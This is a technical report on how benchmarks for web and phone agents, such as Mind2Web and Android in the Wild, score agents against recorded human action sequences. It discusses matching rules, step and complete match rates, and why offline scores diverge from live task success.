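# Recorded human action sequences as the answer key in benchmarks for web and computer-use agents

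## Why agent benchmarks use recorded human sessions as answers

A computer-use agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that operates software through the same interface a person uses. Web agents work inside a browser; others work on phones or desktop machines. A user gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language. The agent looks at the screen, takes an action such as clicking, scrolling or typing, and repeats this until it judges the task done or reaches a step limit. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Several of the best-known benchmarks use recorded human sessions as the answers. A person carried out each task while software logged every action, and the agent earns credit at each step for doing what the person did.

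### One task, recorded and replayed

Suppose the task is to find a one-way flight from Boston to Chicago on 12 June for under $200. The person making the recording opens a travel site, clicks "One way", types Boston, types Chicago, picks the date, presses Search, sorts the results by price and clicks the first one. That makes seven actions once the site is open.

The sequence of screens seen and actions taken in one attempt at a task is a trajectory. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write it as

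$$\tau = ((o_0, a_0), (o_1, a_1), \dots)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action it then takes. The observation may be a screenshot, the code behind the page, or both, and it is always partial: a screenshot shows the window in front and nothing of the other programs running. In the simplest case the agent draws its action from a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i)$ that depends on the observation and the instruction $i$. Most agents also receive some history of what came before.

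A demonstration is a trajectory recorded from a person doing the task. The gold label is the answer a benchmark treats as correct, which in these benchmarks is the action the person took at each step. If the person clicked 12 June on the fourth screen of a flight-booking task, that click is the gold label for that step.

In offline evaluation, the agent predicts actions on stored screens, and those actions are never executed. At step four, for example, the agent receives the instruction, the fourth screen and usually the person's first three actions, then predicts the next one. Whatever it predicts, step five uses the fifth screen of the recording, so a mistake at step four cannot affect step five. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) scores each step separately in this way, with the person's earlier actions supplied as history. This report calls the method recorded-history scoring.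 In online evaluation, the agent acts in a live or simulated environment that responds, so the fifth screen results from the agent's own fourth action.

Offline evaluation needs a rule, called action matching, to decide when the agent's action counts as the same as the recorded one. This rule differs between benchmarks. The step match rate is the share of steps at which the agent's action matches the recording; papers also call it step success rate, step accuracy or partial match. A complete match means that every step of a task matched. Some papers, including Mind2Web, report complete matches as the "success rate". This name can mislead, because task success ordinarily means that the agent achieved the user's goal by any route. An agent that skips the recorded sorting step and picks a $180 flight straight from the list has succeeded at the task but failed the complete match.

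### Why not just let the agent try?

The flight task is hard to repeat consistently on a live site. Fares change daily, so there may be no flight under $200 next week, and a redesigned search form can make it impossible to compare this year's agents with last year's. Sager and colleagues count this drift among the main obstacles to reproducing online results, and they ask teams that test on live sites to record the date of the evaluation.

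A travel site also does not report whether a visitor's goal has been met, so a person has to watch and judge. Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) say they evaluate agents offline in *Android in the Wild*, a dataset of recorded phone sessions, because the environment generally supplies no reward signal, and judging an agent in real time takes constant attention and produces errors. They describe their offline method as "cheaper and reproducible at the expense of accuracy."

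Recorded sessions also make testing safer, because an agent that only answers questions about stored screens can't buy a ticket, as it might on a real travel site.

A benchmark can avoid these problems by using a copy of the website that resets after each attempt and includes a program to check the result. Each copy takes a lot of engineering, so these environments tend to be narrow. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* that the interactive test environments of the time each covered no more than 20 applications or websites, except for one collection of simplified, synthetic pages. Recording works on any site or app that a person can open, and Mind2Web used it to cover 137 real websites. In 2023, designers who wanted a broad, realistic test that other laboratories could repeat had few options.

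Two further attractions get less attention in the papers, though their numbers make both visible.

One reason is that the same recordings can be used for training and testing. Agents are commonly trained by behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to reproduce the actions in human demonstrations. A team that has paid for demonstrations to train on can hold some back as a test set at almost no extra cost. Deng and colleagues trained on 1,009 of their 2,350 tasks and kept the rest for testing. The test tasks comprised 252 new tasks on websites that mostly also appear in training, 177 on websites not used in training, and 912 from entire domains not used in training. The step match rate on such tasks is ordinary held-out accuracy, which is a sensible measure of how well a model has learned to imitate but becomes contentious when readers take it as a measure of whether the agent can do the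 job.

Recorded sessions also let a benchmark score each step, which an environment that checks only the final result cannot do. Step scores are useful for comparing agents that fail at nearly every task. On the 252-task test in the Mind2Web paper, the model with the highest step match rate matched 52.0% of steps but only 5.2% of whole tasks, or about 13 tasks. No model matched more than 7.1% of whole tasks. It is hard to rank agents, or to tell whether a change has helped, from differences of five or six tasks. Step match rates on the same test ranged from about 17% to 52%, which makes the differences between models easy to see.

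### From help pages to open-ended goals

Rawles and colleagues credit partial and complete matching to Li, He and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping Natural Language Instructions to Mobile UI Action Sequences*. That paper introduced PixelHelp, a set of 187 tasks that pairs English instructions with the actions people performed on an emulated phone. The step-by-step instructions came from Google's help pages for its Pixel phones. The system had to turn these instructions into the right taps on the right objects, and it predicted the whole sequence correctly 70.59% of the time.

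A recording makes a good answer key when the instructions spell out the steps. If the instructions are to open Settings, tap the network entry and switch on Wi-Fi, anyone who follows them will perform more or less the same actions.

*Enabling Conversational Interaction with Mobile UI using Large Language Models* (2022) tested a prompted language model on PixelHelp and explicitly followed the original paper in reporting partial and complete matches. With one worked example in the prompt, the model got 74.69% of the elements and 31.67% of the complete sequences right.

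Mind2Web, a later benchmark, gives the agent a goal and deliberately leaves out the steps. Deng and colleagues contrast a question about tomorrow's weather in New York with older directives, which would name the field to type in, the button to press and the tab to choose. Android in the Wild, from the same year, also uses short goals for its multi-step tasks. Both benchmarks still scored agents by comparing their actions with a recording.

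A goal, unlike a list of directions, leaves open decisions such as whether to search or browse, whether to filter the results or sort them, and which field to fill in first. The person making the recording decides these things, and each choice enters the answer key on equal terms with the steps the task required. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that several paths can complete the same task and that their offline test may therefore mark good actions as failures. Rawles and colleagues list more lenient scoring as future work.

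Li and colleagues released the next large dataset, AndroidControl, in 2024 with their study of how agents improve as training data grows. Over a year, twenty annotators wrote a high-level goal for each task and, before each action, a short description of what they were about to do. Researchers can therefore test an agent with the goal alone or with an instruction for every step. The second test is much closer to PixelHelp.

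The counts below come from the comparison of datasets in the AndroidControl paper.

| Dataset | Year | Platform | Recordings | Distinct instructions | Apps or websites | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelHelp | 2020 | Android | 187 | 187 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web | 2023 | Web | 2,350 | 2,350 | 137 | 7.3 |
| Android in the Wild | 2023 | Android and web | 715,142 | 30,378 | 357 | 6.5 |
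| AndroidControl | 2024 | Android | 15,283 | 14,548 | 833 | 5.5 |

Each task in Mind2Web has exactly one recording, as does nearly every task in AndroidControl, so the answer key is usually one person's session. In Android in the Wild, 625,542 recordings, about 87% of the total, cover just 306 instructions for Google's own apps. That is about 2,000 recordings per instruction, which should include a fair variety of routes to the same goal. But the published scoring compares the agent with only the episode under test and divides the number of matching actions by that episode's length.

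### Still in use in 2026

Step matching is still used, even though agents have improved greatly since these datasets appeared and many more benchmarks now check results. Sager and colleagues, who reviewed 87 agents and 33 datasets, want task success as the primary measure. For offline datasets, they still recommend publishing the step match rate as a reproducible proxy, to be read with caution, alongside online results where possible.

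Recent papers routinely report how well agents match recorded human actions. In *T2T Technical Report*, Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that converts software tutorial videos into training data for agents, because they say collecting human demonstrations is expensive and hard to scale. They then measure the benefit against human demonstrations. After training, an eight-billion-parameter model's step match rate on AndroidControl rose from 72.57% to 80.36% when the test gave it an instruction for every step. They also test on AgentNetBench, an offline desktop benchmark of 100 trajectories and 1,208 steps.

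*TRACE* (Wang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure to test how much accuracy is lost when its method discards parts of each screenshot to save computation. With full screenshots, the model, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, matches 52.90% of recorded steps on Mind2Web and 60.41% on AndroidControl. At the milder of two compression settings, the method scores 45.52% on Mind2Web, compared with 44.98% for the best rival. Whether a difference of about half a percentage point is meaningful depends a good deal on what the recorded actions are.

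The 52.90% score from 2026 is also a little oddly close to the 52.0% from 2023. The two are not properly comparable, because the older model had trained on Mind2Web's own recordings and read filtered page code, while the newer one works from screenshots. Still, the score alone can't show whether a model stalls at that level because it gets nearly half the steps wrong or because a competent agent has no reason to reproduce a sizeable share of the recorded steps.

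Agents that match recorded human steps about equally often can differ widely in how many tasks they complete. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the same agents on both measures. In its baseline tests on AndroidControl, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 matched 59.84% of recorded steps and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B matched 55.56%. On AITZ, another set of recorded phone sessions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher, 44.52% to 41.30%. On AndroidWorld, where agents act in real apps and are scored on task completion, GPT-5.6 finished 54.46% of the tasks, about twice Qwen3-VL-8B's 27.68%. Some of this gap may arise because the AndroidWorld tasks differ from the recorded ones.

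Agreement with one person's recorded actions must partly measure skill, since an agent that clicks at random will match very little. It may also partly measure how closely the agent resembles that person, including their habits and mistakes, and how well it matches the quirks of the software that logged the actions.

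## How an agent's action is matched against the recording

Benchmarks built on recorded sessions are largely alike in what they show the agent before each answer, but they differ a good deal in how closely the answer must match what the person did. The same agent can therefore score well under one rule and poorly under another.

### Replaying a recording

In recorded-history scoring, the software repeats the same routine at every step:

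1. It loads the recorded screen, the user's instruction and the person's earlier actions.
2. It asks the agent for one action.
3. It compares that action with the person's and notes a 1 for a match or a 0 for a miss.
4. It discards the agent's action.
5. It loads the next recorded screen, which shows the result of what the person did.

For a recording with steps numbered $0$ to $T-1$, this amounts to

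$$\hat a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid i, o_t, h_t), \qquad h_t = \phi(o_0, a_0, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = \mathbf{1}[\hat a_t \text{ matches } a_t]$$

where $\hat a_t$ is the agent's action, $a_t$ is the person's, $h_t$ is the history and $m_t$ is the mark for the step. The function $\phi$ cuts the history down to what a given model can take in, for instance by dropping older screenshots. It comes from Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*. Their paper introduces GUIEvalKit, a toolkit that runs more than 30 models through five phone benchmarks in this way, and HyperTrack, a dataset of 16,080 recorded tasks in Chinese apps.

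The agent therefore never has to continue from its own actions. If it picks "Round trip" on the first screen of the flight task, the second screen still shows "One way" selected. The agent loses credit for one of the seven steps, but its mistake doesn't carry over to the later ones.

The replay also overrides harmless departures from the recording. If an agent chooses to enter Chicago before Boston, the next screen still shows Boston filled in and Chicago empty. The score therefore can't show whether the agent would notice and recover from an error, or whether its choices form a workable plan.

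Qu and colleagues tried a compromise they call semi-online evaluation. When the agent's action matches the recorded one, the agent's own action and reasoning go into the history for later steps. When the actions differ, the person's action goes in as usual. All eight models in their main comparison scored higher this way, by 0.05 to 3.66 percentage points on average across the five benchmarks. A ninth, smaller model scored slightly lower. The screens still come from the recording, so a wrong tap doesn't change what the agent sees next.

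### Mind2Web: the right element and the right operation

Mind2Web stores each action as an element on the page, such as a button or a text field, and an operation on it: Click, Type or Select Option. For Type and Select Option, the record also includes the text or the option. Mind2Web records hovering and pressing Enter as Click.

**Element accuracy** is the share of steps at which the agent picks an acceptable element. A step can have several acceptable elements because web pages nest elements inside one another. For example, a button often contains a separate text element, and clicking either one has the same effect. The software finds the clickable element nearest to the one the person chose, which may be that same element or one that contains it. It accepts this clickable element and every visible element inside its borders.

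Deng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which the search had returned a different element from the recorded one, and found the method sound. That check would not cover cases where the person clicked a large element, such as the whole result card for a flight. Taken literally, the rule would then also accept a click on a small "save" icon inside the card, which does something else.

**Operation F1** compares the predicted operation with the recorded one word by word. If the prediction has $|P|$ words, the recording has $|G|$, and they share $c$, then

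$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{|P| + |G|}$$

A click is scored as either right or wrong, but typed text can earn partial credit. If the person typed "Boston" and the agent typed "Boston Logan", then "TYPE Boston" is compared with "TYPE Boston Logan". The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both, which is $(2 \times 2)/(2 + 3) = 4/5 = 0.8$.

The step match has no partial credit. With $E_t$ for the set of acceptable elements, $\hat e_t$ for the agent's element, and $\hat u_t$ and $u_t$ for the predicted and recorded operations including any text,

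$$m_t = \mathbf{1}[\hat e_t \in E_t] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\hat u_t = u_t]$$

"Boston Logan" therefore scores 0.8 on operation F1 but does not count as a step match. The model with the highest step match rate, 52.0%, had an element accuracy of 55.1%, so nearly all of its misses came from choosing the wrong element.

To get a score for the whole test set, Deng and colleagues work out the rate for each task and then average over the $N$ tasks:

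$$\text{step match rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=0}^{T_j-1} m_{j,t}, \qquad \text{complete match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\prod_{t=0}^{T_j-1} m_{j,t}$$

This gives a two-step task as much weight as a ten-step one. An agent that matches both steps of the short task and five steps of the long one scores 75%, although it matched only 7 of 12 steps, or 58%. The product in the second formula is 0 if the agent misses any step.

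### Android in the Wild: close enough on the screen

Android in the Wild records screenshots and finger positions, but no page code to identify what the person touched. Rawles and colleagues therefore compare positions, after checking that the agent's action and the recorded one are the same type. The types are gestures, typing, presses of the back, home and enter buttons, and two declarations that end a task as complete or impossible. A gesture counts as a tap if the finger lifts no more than 4% of the screen away from where it touched down, and as a scroll otherwise.

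An agent's tap matches the recorded tap if the two land within 14% of the screen of each other, or if both land in the same detected box after the software enlarges it to 240% of its original size. Programs that find text and icons in the screenshot produce these boxes, and their output is noisy. A box may cover the word "Search" but not the button around it, which gives some reason for enlarging it.

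Two scrolls match if both are vertical or both are horizontal. Any other two actions match if they are the same type. When both actions are typing, the software doesn't compare the words typed.

The partial score is the step match rate for one recording, and a score of 1 is a complete match.

These tolerances are generous. The software scales the screen's height and width to 1 each before measuring distance, so on a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, a tap can miss by 151 pixels sideways or 336 pixels vertically and still match. The accepted region covers about 6% of the screen, not counting any enlarged box.

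### Rules in 2026 papers

The 14% figure is still in use, but not always with the same meaning. Yu and colleagues report a score for clicks that land no farther from the recorded point than 14% of the screen's width. On the same screen, this is a radius of 151 pixels and covers less than 3% of the area. Their main step score is stricter and requires the click to land inside the target element's box. Qu and colleagues use a similar rule for HyperTrack, where annotators drew a box around the target of each recorded click.

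| Rule | Tap or click | Typed text | Scroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | An acceptable element | Must match | Not recorded |
| Android in the Wild | Within 14% of the screen, or in the same enlarged box | Not compared | Same axis |
| HyperTrack, exact match | Inside the annotator's box | Must be identical | Same direction |
| Yu and colleagues, main step score | Inside the target's box | Must match | Same direction |

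Both 2026 papers also report how often the agent picks the right type of action, regardless of its target. Models can rank very differently on this score than on step match rate, because an agent that correctly chooses to click may still click the wrong thing. In Yu and colleagues' baseline tests on AndroidControl, GPT-5.6 had the lowest type score of four models, at 71.92%, but the highest step match rate, at 59.84%. GUI-Owl-7B had a slightly better type score, 73.23%, but matched only 40.40% of steps.

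GUI-Owl-7B's results also show why comparing scores across papers is risky. Qu and colleagues report that it matches 72.01% of AndroidControl steps when given only the goal, about 32 points more than in Yu and colleagues' test. Qu and colleagues used each model's recommended prompt and left out the steps that open an app, while Yu and colleagues put every agent in a common set-up that also supplied a structured list of what was on the screen. The matching rule therefore can't account for the whole gap.

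Papers also differ in how they treat actions that a model cannot express. Rawles and colleagues tested a prompted language model, PaLM 2, that could tap only on detected text and icons. In 33% of the standard test recordings, the person had tapped somewhere else at least once, and the model could not match those steps. With five worked examples in its prompt, it scored 39.6% on all steps and 58% on the steps it could express, a gap of about 18 points due to the output format.

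Qu and colleagues leave such steps out. They score a step only if the predicted action is in both the model's and the benchmark's list of actions, and they report results only for tasks where at least 95% of steps meet that condition. This is fairer to models with unusual action lists, but the set of scored steps depends partly on the agent's answers, because the toolkit drops a step instead of marking it wrong when the model answers with something outside the shared list. The 95% condition keeps this effect small.

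### One task under two rules

A short task shows the difference between a loose and a strict rule most clearly. Suppose someone books the Boston to Chicago flight on a phone, with "One way" and Boston already filled in, and the recording has five steps. The calendar's seven columns take up 90% of the screen's width, so neighbouring days are about 12.9% of the width apart.

| Step | Person | Agent | Android in the Wild | HyperTrack exact match |
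|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taps the destination field | Taps the same field | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Types "Chicago" | Types "Chicago, IL" | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Taps 12 June | Taps 13 June | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Taps Search | Taps the edge of Search | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Scrolls down the results | Scrolls up | 1 | 0 |
| | | **Step match rate** | **5/5 = 100%** | **2/5 = 40%** |
| | | **Complete match** | **Yes** | **No** |

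An agent that chose the wrong day still gets full marks under the Android in the Wild rule. Its tap on 13 June matches because it falls within 14% of the screen distance from the recorded point, and the last step passes because the agent's scroll and the recorded one are both vertical. The agent could also have typed "Denver" at the second step without losing marks.

The HyperTrack rule correctly marks the date and the scroll as wrong, but it also marks "Chicago, IL" as wrong, which most travel sites would accept. The second and third steps would also fail under Mind2Web's rules, the second because the text differs and the third because 13 June is a separate element. Mind2Web does not record scrolling, so the fifth step would not exist there.

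False credit of this kind is most likely where buttons are small and close together, as in calendars, keyboards and toolbars. A smaller radius reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Qu and colleagues grouped a model's repeated clicks to count its distinct choices, using a radius of 7% of the screen, half the Android in the Wild tolerance. This still merged clicks on different buttons in one crowded corner of a page. They kept that radius because smaller ones split clicks on a single button into several supposed choices. At 0.5% of the screen, the average number of choices counted per step rose from 2.98 to 8.34.

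Rawles and colleagues describe the automated complete-match score as a lower bound on the true score, since people who checked a sample of runs usually gave higher scores. That can be true on average if the matching rule rejects more correct actions than it accepts wrong ones, but it doesn't necessarily hold for an individual run, as the flight example shows.

### From steps to whole tasks

One miss anywhere rules out a complete match, so the rate falls quickly as tasks get longer. If an agent matches each step with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it matches all $T$ steps with probability $p^T$. At $p = 0.9$ and seven steps, which is close to Mind2Web's average length, this gives

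$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48$$

If an agent has a 90% chance of matching each step, independently of the others, its chance of matching every step of a 15-step task is 0.21. Fifteen steps is about the average in GUI Odyssey, a dataset of phone tasks that run across several apps. Under the same assumption, an agent needs to match nearly 91% of its steps to match half of all seven-step tasks completely.

The formula underestimates how many tasks models match in Mind2Web's own results. For the model that matched 52.0% of steps, it predicts $0.52^7 \approx 0.010$, or two to three of the 252 tasks, but the model matched 5.2% of them. The gap is wider on websites that the model had not trained on. It matched 38.9% of steps there, which gives a prediction of about 0.1% of tasks, but it matched 5.1%.

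The main reason is probably that tasks differ in length and difficulty, and the short and easy ones contribute most of the complete matches. Suppose half the tasks take four steps and half take ten, so the average is still seven, and the agent has a 52% chance of a match at every step. It would completely match 7.3% of the short tasks and 0.1% of the long ones, or 3.7% overall.

Differences in difficulty have the same effect. If every task takes seven steps, and the agent matches 70% of steps in half the tasks and 34% in the other half, it still averages 52% of steps but now matches 4.1% of whole tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to differences in how websites are designed, which would concentrate an agent's misses on certain sites.

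The step match rate and the complete match rate can therefore move in opposite directions. The next-smaller model in the Mind2Web tests matched fewer steps (50.3%) but more whole tasks (7.1%). The difference in whole tasks is about five, which may be due to chance.

Giving an agent many attempts at each step raises the share of recordings it matches in full, but perhaps by less than one would expect. Qu and colleagues sampled 512 answers per model at each of 3,438 steps from 419 recordings. They report that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking matched 87.75% of steps and 33.65% of whole recordings. The step figure seems to count a step as matched if any of the sampled answers matched, since the same model averages about 55% with a single answer. If so, the model never matched about one step in eight, even with 512 attempts at each. It may lack the skill those steps require, or the recorded choice may have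 been arbitrary.

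## Correct actions that the recording marks wrong

When an agent's action differs from the recorded one, the agent may have made a mistake or chosen another good way to proceed. Step matching scores both as 0. A valid action is one that leaves the agent able to complete the task correctly. An uncredited valid action is a valid action that scores 0 because the person in the recording did something else.

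Deng and colleagues acknowledge that Mind2Web can mark correct actions wrong, but they don't estimate how often. The dataset stores only the pages visited by the person who recorded the task, so an action that leads to any other page fails immediately.

### Five kinds of alternative

The smallest difference is a click on the same control at another level of the page's code, such as the icon inside a Search button. According to Deng and colleagues, Mind2Web's scoring rule accepts these inner elements. But in *ScribeAgent*, Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024) found that their agent, trained on workflows people had recorded with the commercial tool Scribe, was often marked wrong for picking an element inside the labelled one. They describe Mind2Web's evaluation as a strict comparison of element identifiers in which only the outermost element carries the label. The two accounts are hard to reconcile,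 and neither paper explains the difference. When Shen and colleagues accepted inner elements, and in one of their two set-ups also compared the elements' type and text, element accuracy and complete matches rose by an average of 8%.

Two separate controls can also do the same job. Many Android apps show a back arrow at the top of the screen, and the phone has its own back button. The two usually lead to the same place, but Rawles and colleagues point out that their matching rule treats them as different actions. Shen and colleagues give an example from the web, where someone on the first page of search results can reach the second by clicking either "Next" or "2".

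Some steps can come in any order. A traveller searching for flights can enter either the destination or the date first and get the same results. Sager and colleagues contrast form-filling with tasks such as proposing a meeting time, where the agent has to look up the user's availability first.

Free order becomes expensive as forms get longer. Suppose a form has $n$ fields and the agent picks at random among those still empty. Its chance of matching the person is $1/n$ at the first step, $1/(n-1)$ at the second, and so on up to 1 at the last, so

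$$\text{expected step match} = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right), \qquad \text{chance of a complete match} = \frac{1}{n!}$$

With four fields, an agent that fills in everything correctly but in a random order matches 52% of steps on average and gets a complete match about 4% of the time. The replay reduces the penalty a little. An agent that would only swap the first two fields loses one step instead of two, because the second screen shows the person's first field already filled in, so the agent fills in the other one, as the person did.

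An agent may also take a different route. Suppose the task is to find out how long a shop takes to pay refunds, and the person in the recording clicks Menu, Help, Returns and then "Refund times". An agent might instead start by typing "refund times" into the search box. That step is marked wrong, and the agent is next given the recorded page with the menu open. If it then follows the person's route, it matches three of the four steps. If it uses the search box whenever one is visible, it may match only the last step, where the link it needs is already on the screen.

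Scrolling has a similar problem. In *BacktrackAgent*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that their phone agent matched the text part of the recorded action for 84.46% of clicks but only 55.33% of scrolls. They say that an agent usually scrolls because nothing on the current page has what it needs, and that there may be more than one sensible way to keep looking.

The remaining kind is a detour that the agent later corrects. Suppose it opens the "Multi-city" tab by mistake, notices the extra airport fields, goes back to "One way" and gets the right flight two actions late. Opening the wrong tab was a valid action, since the agent could still finish the task, but few people would call it correct, and a benchmark could reasonably refuse to credit it. The larger problem is that the agent never gets a chance to recover in a replay.

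Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest how much it matters when a recording marks correct actions wrong. Their agent carries out an action and compares the screens before and after it. One component checks that the action was executable and changed something, a second checks whether it helped, and a third proposes a replacement if either check fails. They tested the agent on Mobile3M, a collection of screens from 49 apps. A program built the collection by trying the available actions on each page and storing the results, so it covers many actions that the recorded path doesn't include.

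The agent reached the final page of the recorded path in 48.46% of runs without the checks and 54.11% with them. Wu and colleagues also tried a version for datasets that store only one path, in which the checking components were given the screen from before the action with the intended action drawn on it. That version reached the final page in 49.16% of runs, so nearly all of the benefit depended on checking the action's actual result.

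The labeling problem also affects the components that check an agent's actions. Wu and colleagues trained the judging component to treat generated actions as errors if they didn't match the recording, but some of those actions were presumably good alternatives.

### A faultless agent that scores 75%

An example separates the effect of valid alternative actions from the effect of mistakes. Suppose a user has an old booking open in a travel app and wants the cheapest one-way flight from Boston to Chicago on 12 June. "One way" and Boston are already filled in, and entering a destination or a date takes one action each. The task has six steps, and three of them have two valid actions each.

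| Step | Recorded action | Other valid action | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tap the app's back arrow | Press the phone's back button | 1/2 |
| 2 | Enter Chicago | Enter 12 June | 1/2 |
| 3 | Enter 12 June | None | 1 |
| 4 | Tap Search | None | 1 |
| 5 | Tap the "Cheapest" tab | Tap "Sort by price" | 1/2 |
| 6 | Tap the first flight | None | 1 |

An agent that never makes a mistake, and picks evenly where it has a choice, gets these scores:

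$$\text{step match rate} = \frac{3 \times 1 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{6} = 75\%, \qquad \text{complete match} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 12.5\%, \qquad \text{task success} = 100\%$$

The third step has only one valid action because the replay has already entered Chicago, whichever field the agent chose at the second.

All three agents book the right flight every time, but fixed preferences can raise or lower an agent's score without making it more or less capable. An agent that always shares the recorded person's preferences scores 100% on both matching measures, while one that always prefers the alternative matches 50% of steps and never gets a complete match.

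If a share $f$ of a benchmark's steps has two valid actions, and a faultless agent picks evenly between them, its expected step match rate is $1 - f/2$. A model in 2026 still matched only 52.90% of Mind2Web's steps. For a faultless agent to score that low, about 94% of steps would need two valid actions, or about 63% would need four equally likely ones. Both figures seem high for tasks that include pressing Search and picking a named date, so real mistakes probably account for a good part of the mismatches.

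### What human checks and live runs found

Rawles and colleagues had people watch and judge one of their agents, a model trained on Android in the Wild, as it attempted tasks in Google's apps. They judged an average of 86.5 episodes from each of four test sets: a standard one and three that changed the Android version or the wording of the instructions. Where people scored the agent higher than the automated complete match did, Rawles and colleagues attributed the difference to the alternative actions available.

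With only about 86 episodes, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. The human check was also stricter than task success, because one incorrect action failed the whole episode even if the agent later reached the goal. An agent could therefore pass using different controls or a different route from the recording, but not if it took a wrong step and then corrected it.

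Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) later counted both in a test on live websites, reported in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. Their agent, SeeAct, was built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read screenshots. The model first describes the next action in words, and a second stage, called grounding, turns the description into a click on a particular element or text typed into it. They ran SeeAct on the real sites for 90 Mind2Web tasks, 30 from each test set. A person watched each run, stopped harmful actions such as placing an order, and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

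"GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded" compares SeeAct with two agents that read only the page's code. One is a prompted GPT-4, and the other is FLAN-T5-XL, a much smaller model trained on Mind2Web's recordings. The paper also tests a version of SeeAct in which a person did the grounding, to see how good the model's plans were.

| Agent | Steps matched | Complete match | No more than one miss | Task success on live sites |
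|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 44.5% | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4 | 29.7% | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 37.9% | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, human grounding | 63.0% | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

The step figures are averages over the three test sets. FLAN-T5-XL's comes from the full sets and the others from 30 tasks in each.

Sager and colleagues cite the SeeAct paper as showing that the agent's success rate rose from 12% to 36% when it ran online. The paper reports 12.2% and 37.8%, and the 12.2% counts tasks with one missed step as successes. When every step had to match the recording, SeeAct succeeded on only 3 of the 90 tasks, while on live sites it completed 34.

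Allowing one missed step per task still leaves most of the difference unexplained. SeeAct missed at most one recorded step on 11 offline tasks, so if the live tasks were the same, at least 23 of its 34 live successes came on tasks where it had missed two or more. The two task lists differed slightly, because Zheng and colleagues updated dates and replaced tasks that website changes had made impossible. A model can also behave differently from one run to the next. But these factors are unlikely to explain a gap of this size, and Zheng and colleagues attribute it to tasks having several workable plans.

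Some of the gap must also come from agents recovering from errors, which was possible on the live sites but not in the recordings. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4V detects that a website has rejected a phone number because of its format and describes the action needed to correct it. The published success rates don't separate runs like this from runs that took a different route from the recording.

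Wu and colleagues' results show a similar gap on a larger set of tasks. On Mobile3M's 2,689 test tasks, their agent reached the recorded final page in 54.11% of cases but matched the whole recorded path in only 33.51%. In about 550 tasks, or 38% of those where it reached the page, the agent took a path that differed from the recording. The six other trained models in their comparison had gaps of 15 to 18 percentage points. Reaching the final page is only a proxy for success, since an agent might get there after typing the wrong thing.

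A single recurring difference from the recording can eliminate almost all complete matches. When the page was first narrowed to 50 candidate elements, the larger version of ScribeAgent matched about 51% of steps on each of Mind2Web's three test sets, but it matched no whole tasks on two of them and 2.3% on the third. The model that Deng and colleagues trained on Mind2Web matched a similar share of steps on the 252-task test and 5.2% of whole tasks.

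Shen and colleagues found that ScribeAgent tends to click a text field before typing in it, whereas Mind2Web records typing as one action. This difference in convention doesn't affect whether the agent can fill in a form, but an agent that clicks first will be marked wrong on a step in nearly every task that involves typing. Working with GPT-4o, the same model completed 53.0% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of working websites that checks the outcome. Because those tasks are different, this result doesn't show how many of the Mind2Web tasks ScribeAgent would have finished.

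### Which offline scores are lower bounds

Like Rawles and colleagues, Sager and colleagues treat the complete match rate as a lower bound, in their case on an agent's true task success rate. This is reasonable because an agent that matches every step receives the same screens and history that its own actions would have produced. A live run would therefore repeat the recorded session and end in the same place. Every complete match is then a success, and any successes by other routes would raise the true rate further.

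The argument needs several things to be true:

- The matching rule accepts only actions that have the same effect as the recorded one. Android in the Wild's rule can accept a tap on 13 June in place of 12 June.
- The person in the recording completed the task correctly.
- The website or app still behaves as it did on the day of the recording.
- The agent knows when to stop. Mind2Web has no action for declaring a task finished, so the offline test ends when the recording does, while a live agent could carry on and undo its work.

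Where these conditions hold, the bound is valid, and it held for all four agents in Zheng and colleagues' test. But it can be so loose that it gives little information. SeeAct had a complete match rate of 3.3% and an actual success rate of 37.8%, but the same match rate would have been equally compatible with a success rate of 5% or 90%.

The bound no longer holds once the score allows a miss. FLAN-T5-XL had at most one miss on 22 of the 90 tasks but completed only 8 on live sites. Assuming again that the tasks were the same, at least 14 of those 22 failed on live sites. An allowed miss may be a harmless alternative or a mistake that would have ended a live run, and the offline score counts both the same way. Changes to the websites since the model's training data was collected may also have lowered its live results.

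Sager and colleagues call the step match rate a conservative estimate of how often an agent's individual actions are correct. That is reasonable if the matching rule is strict, because some unmatched steps are valid actions. But the rate is not a lower bound on task success. FLAN-T5-XL matched 44.5% of steps and completed 8.9% of live tasks. The rate can also be lower than task success, as in the six-step example, where the faultless agent matches 75% of steps and completes every task.

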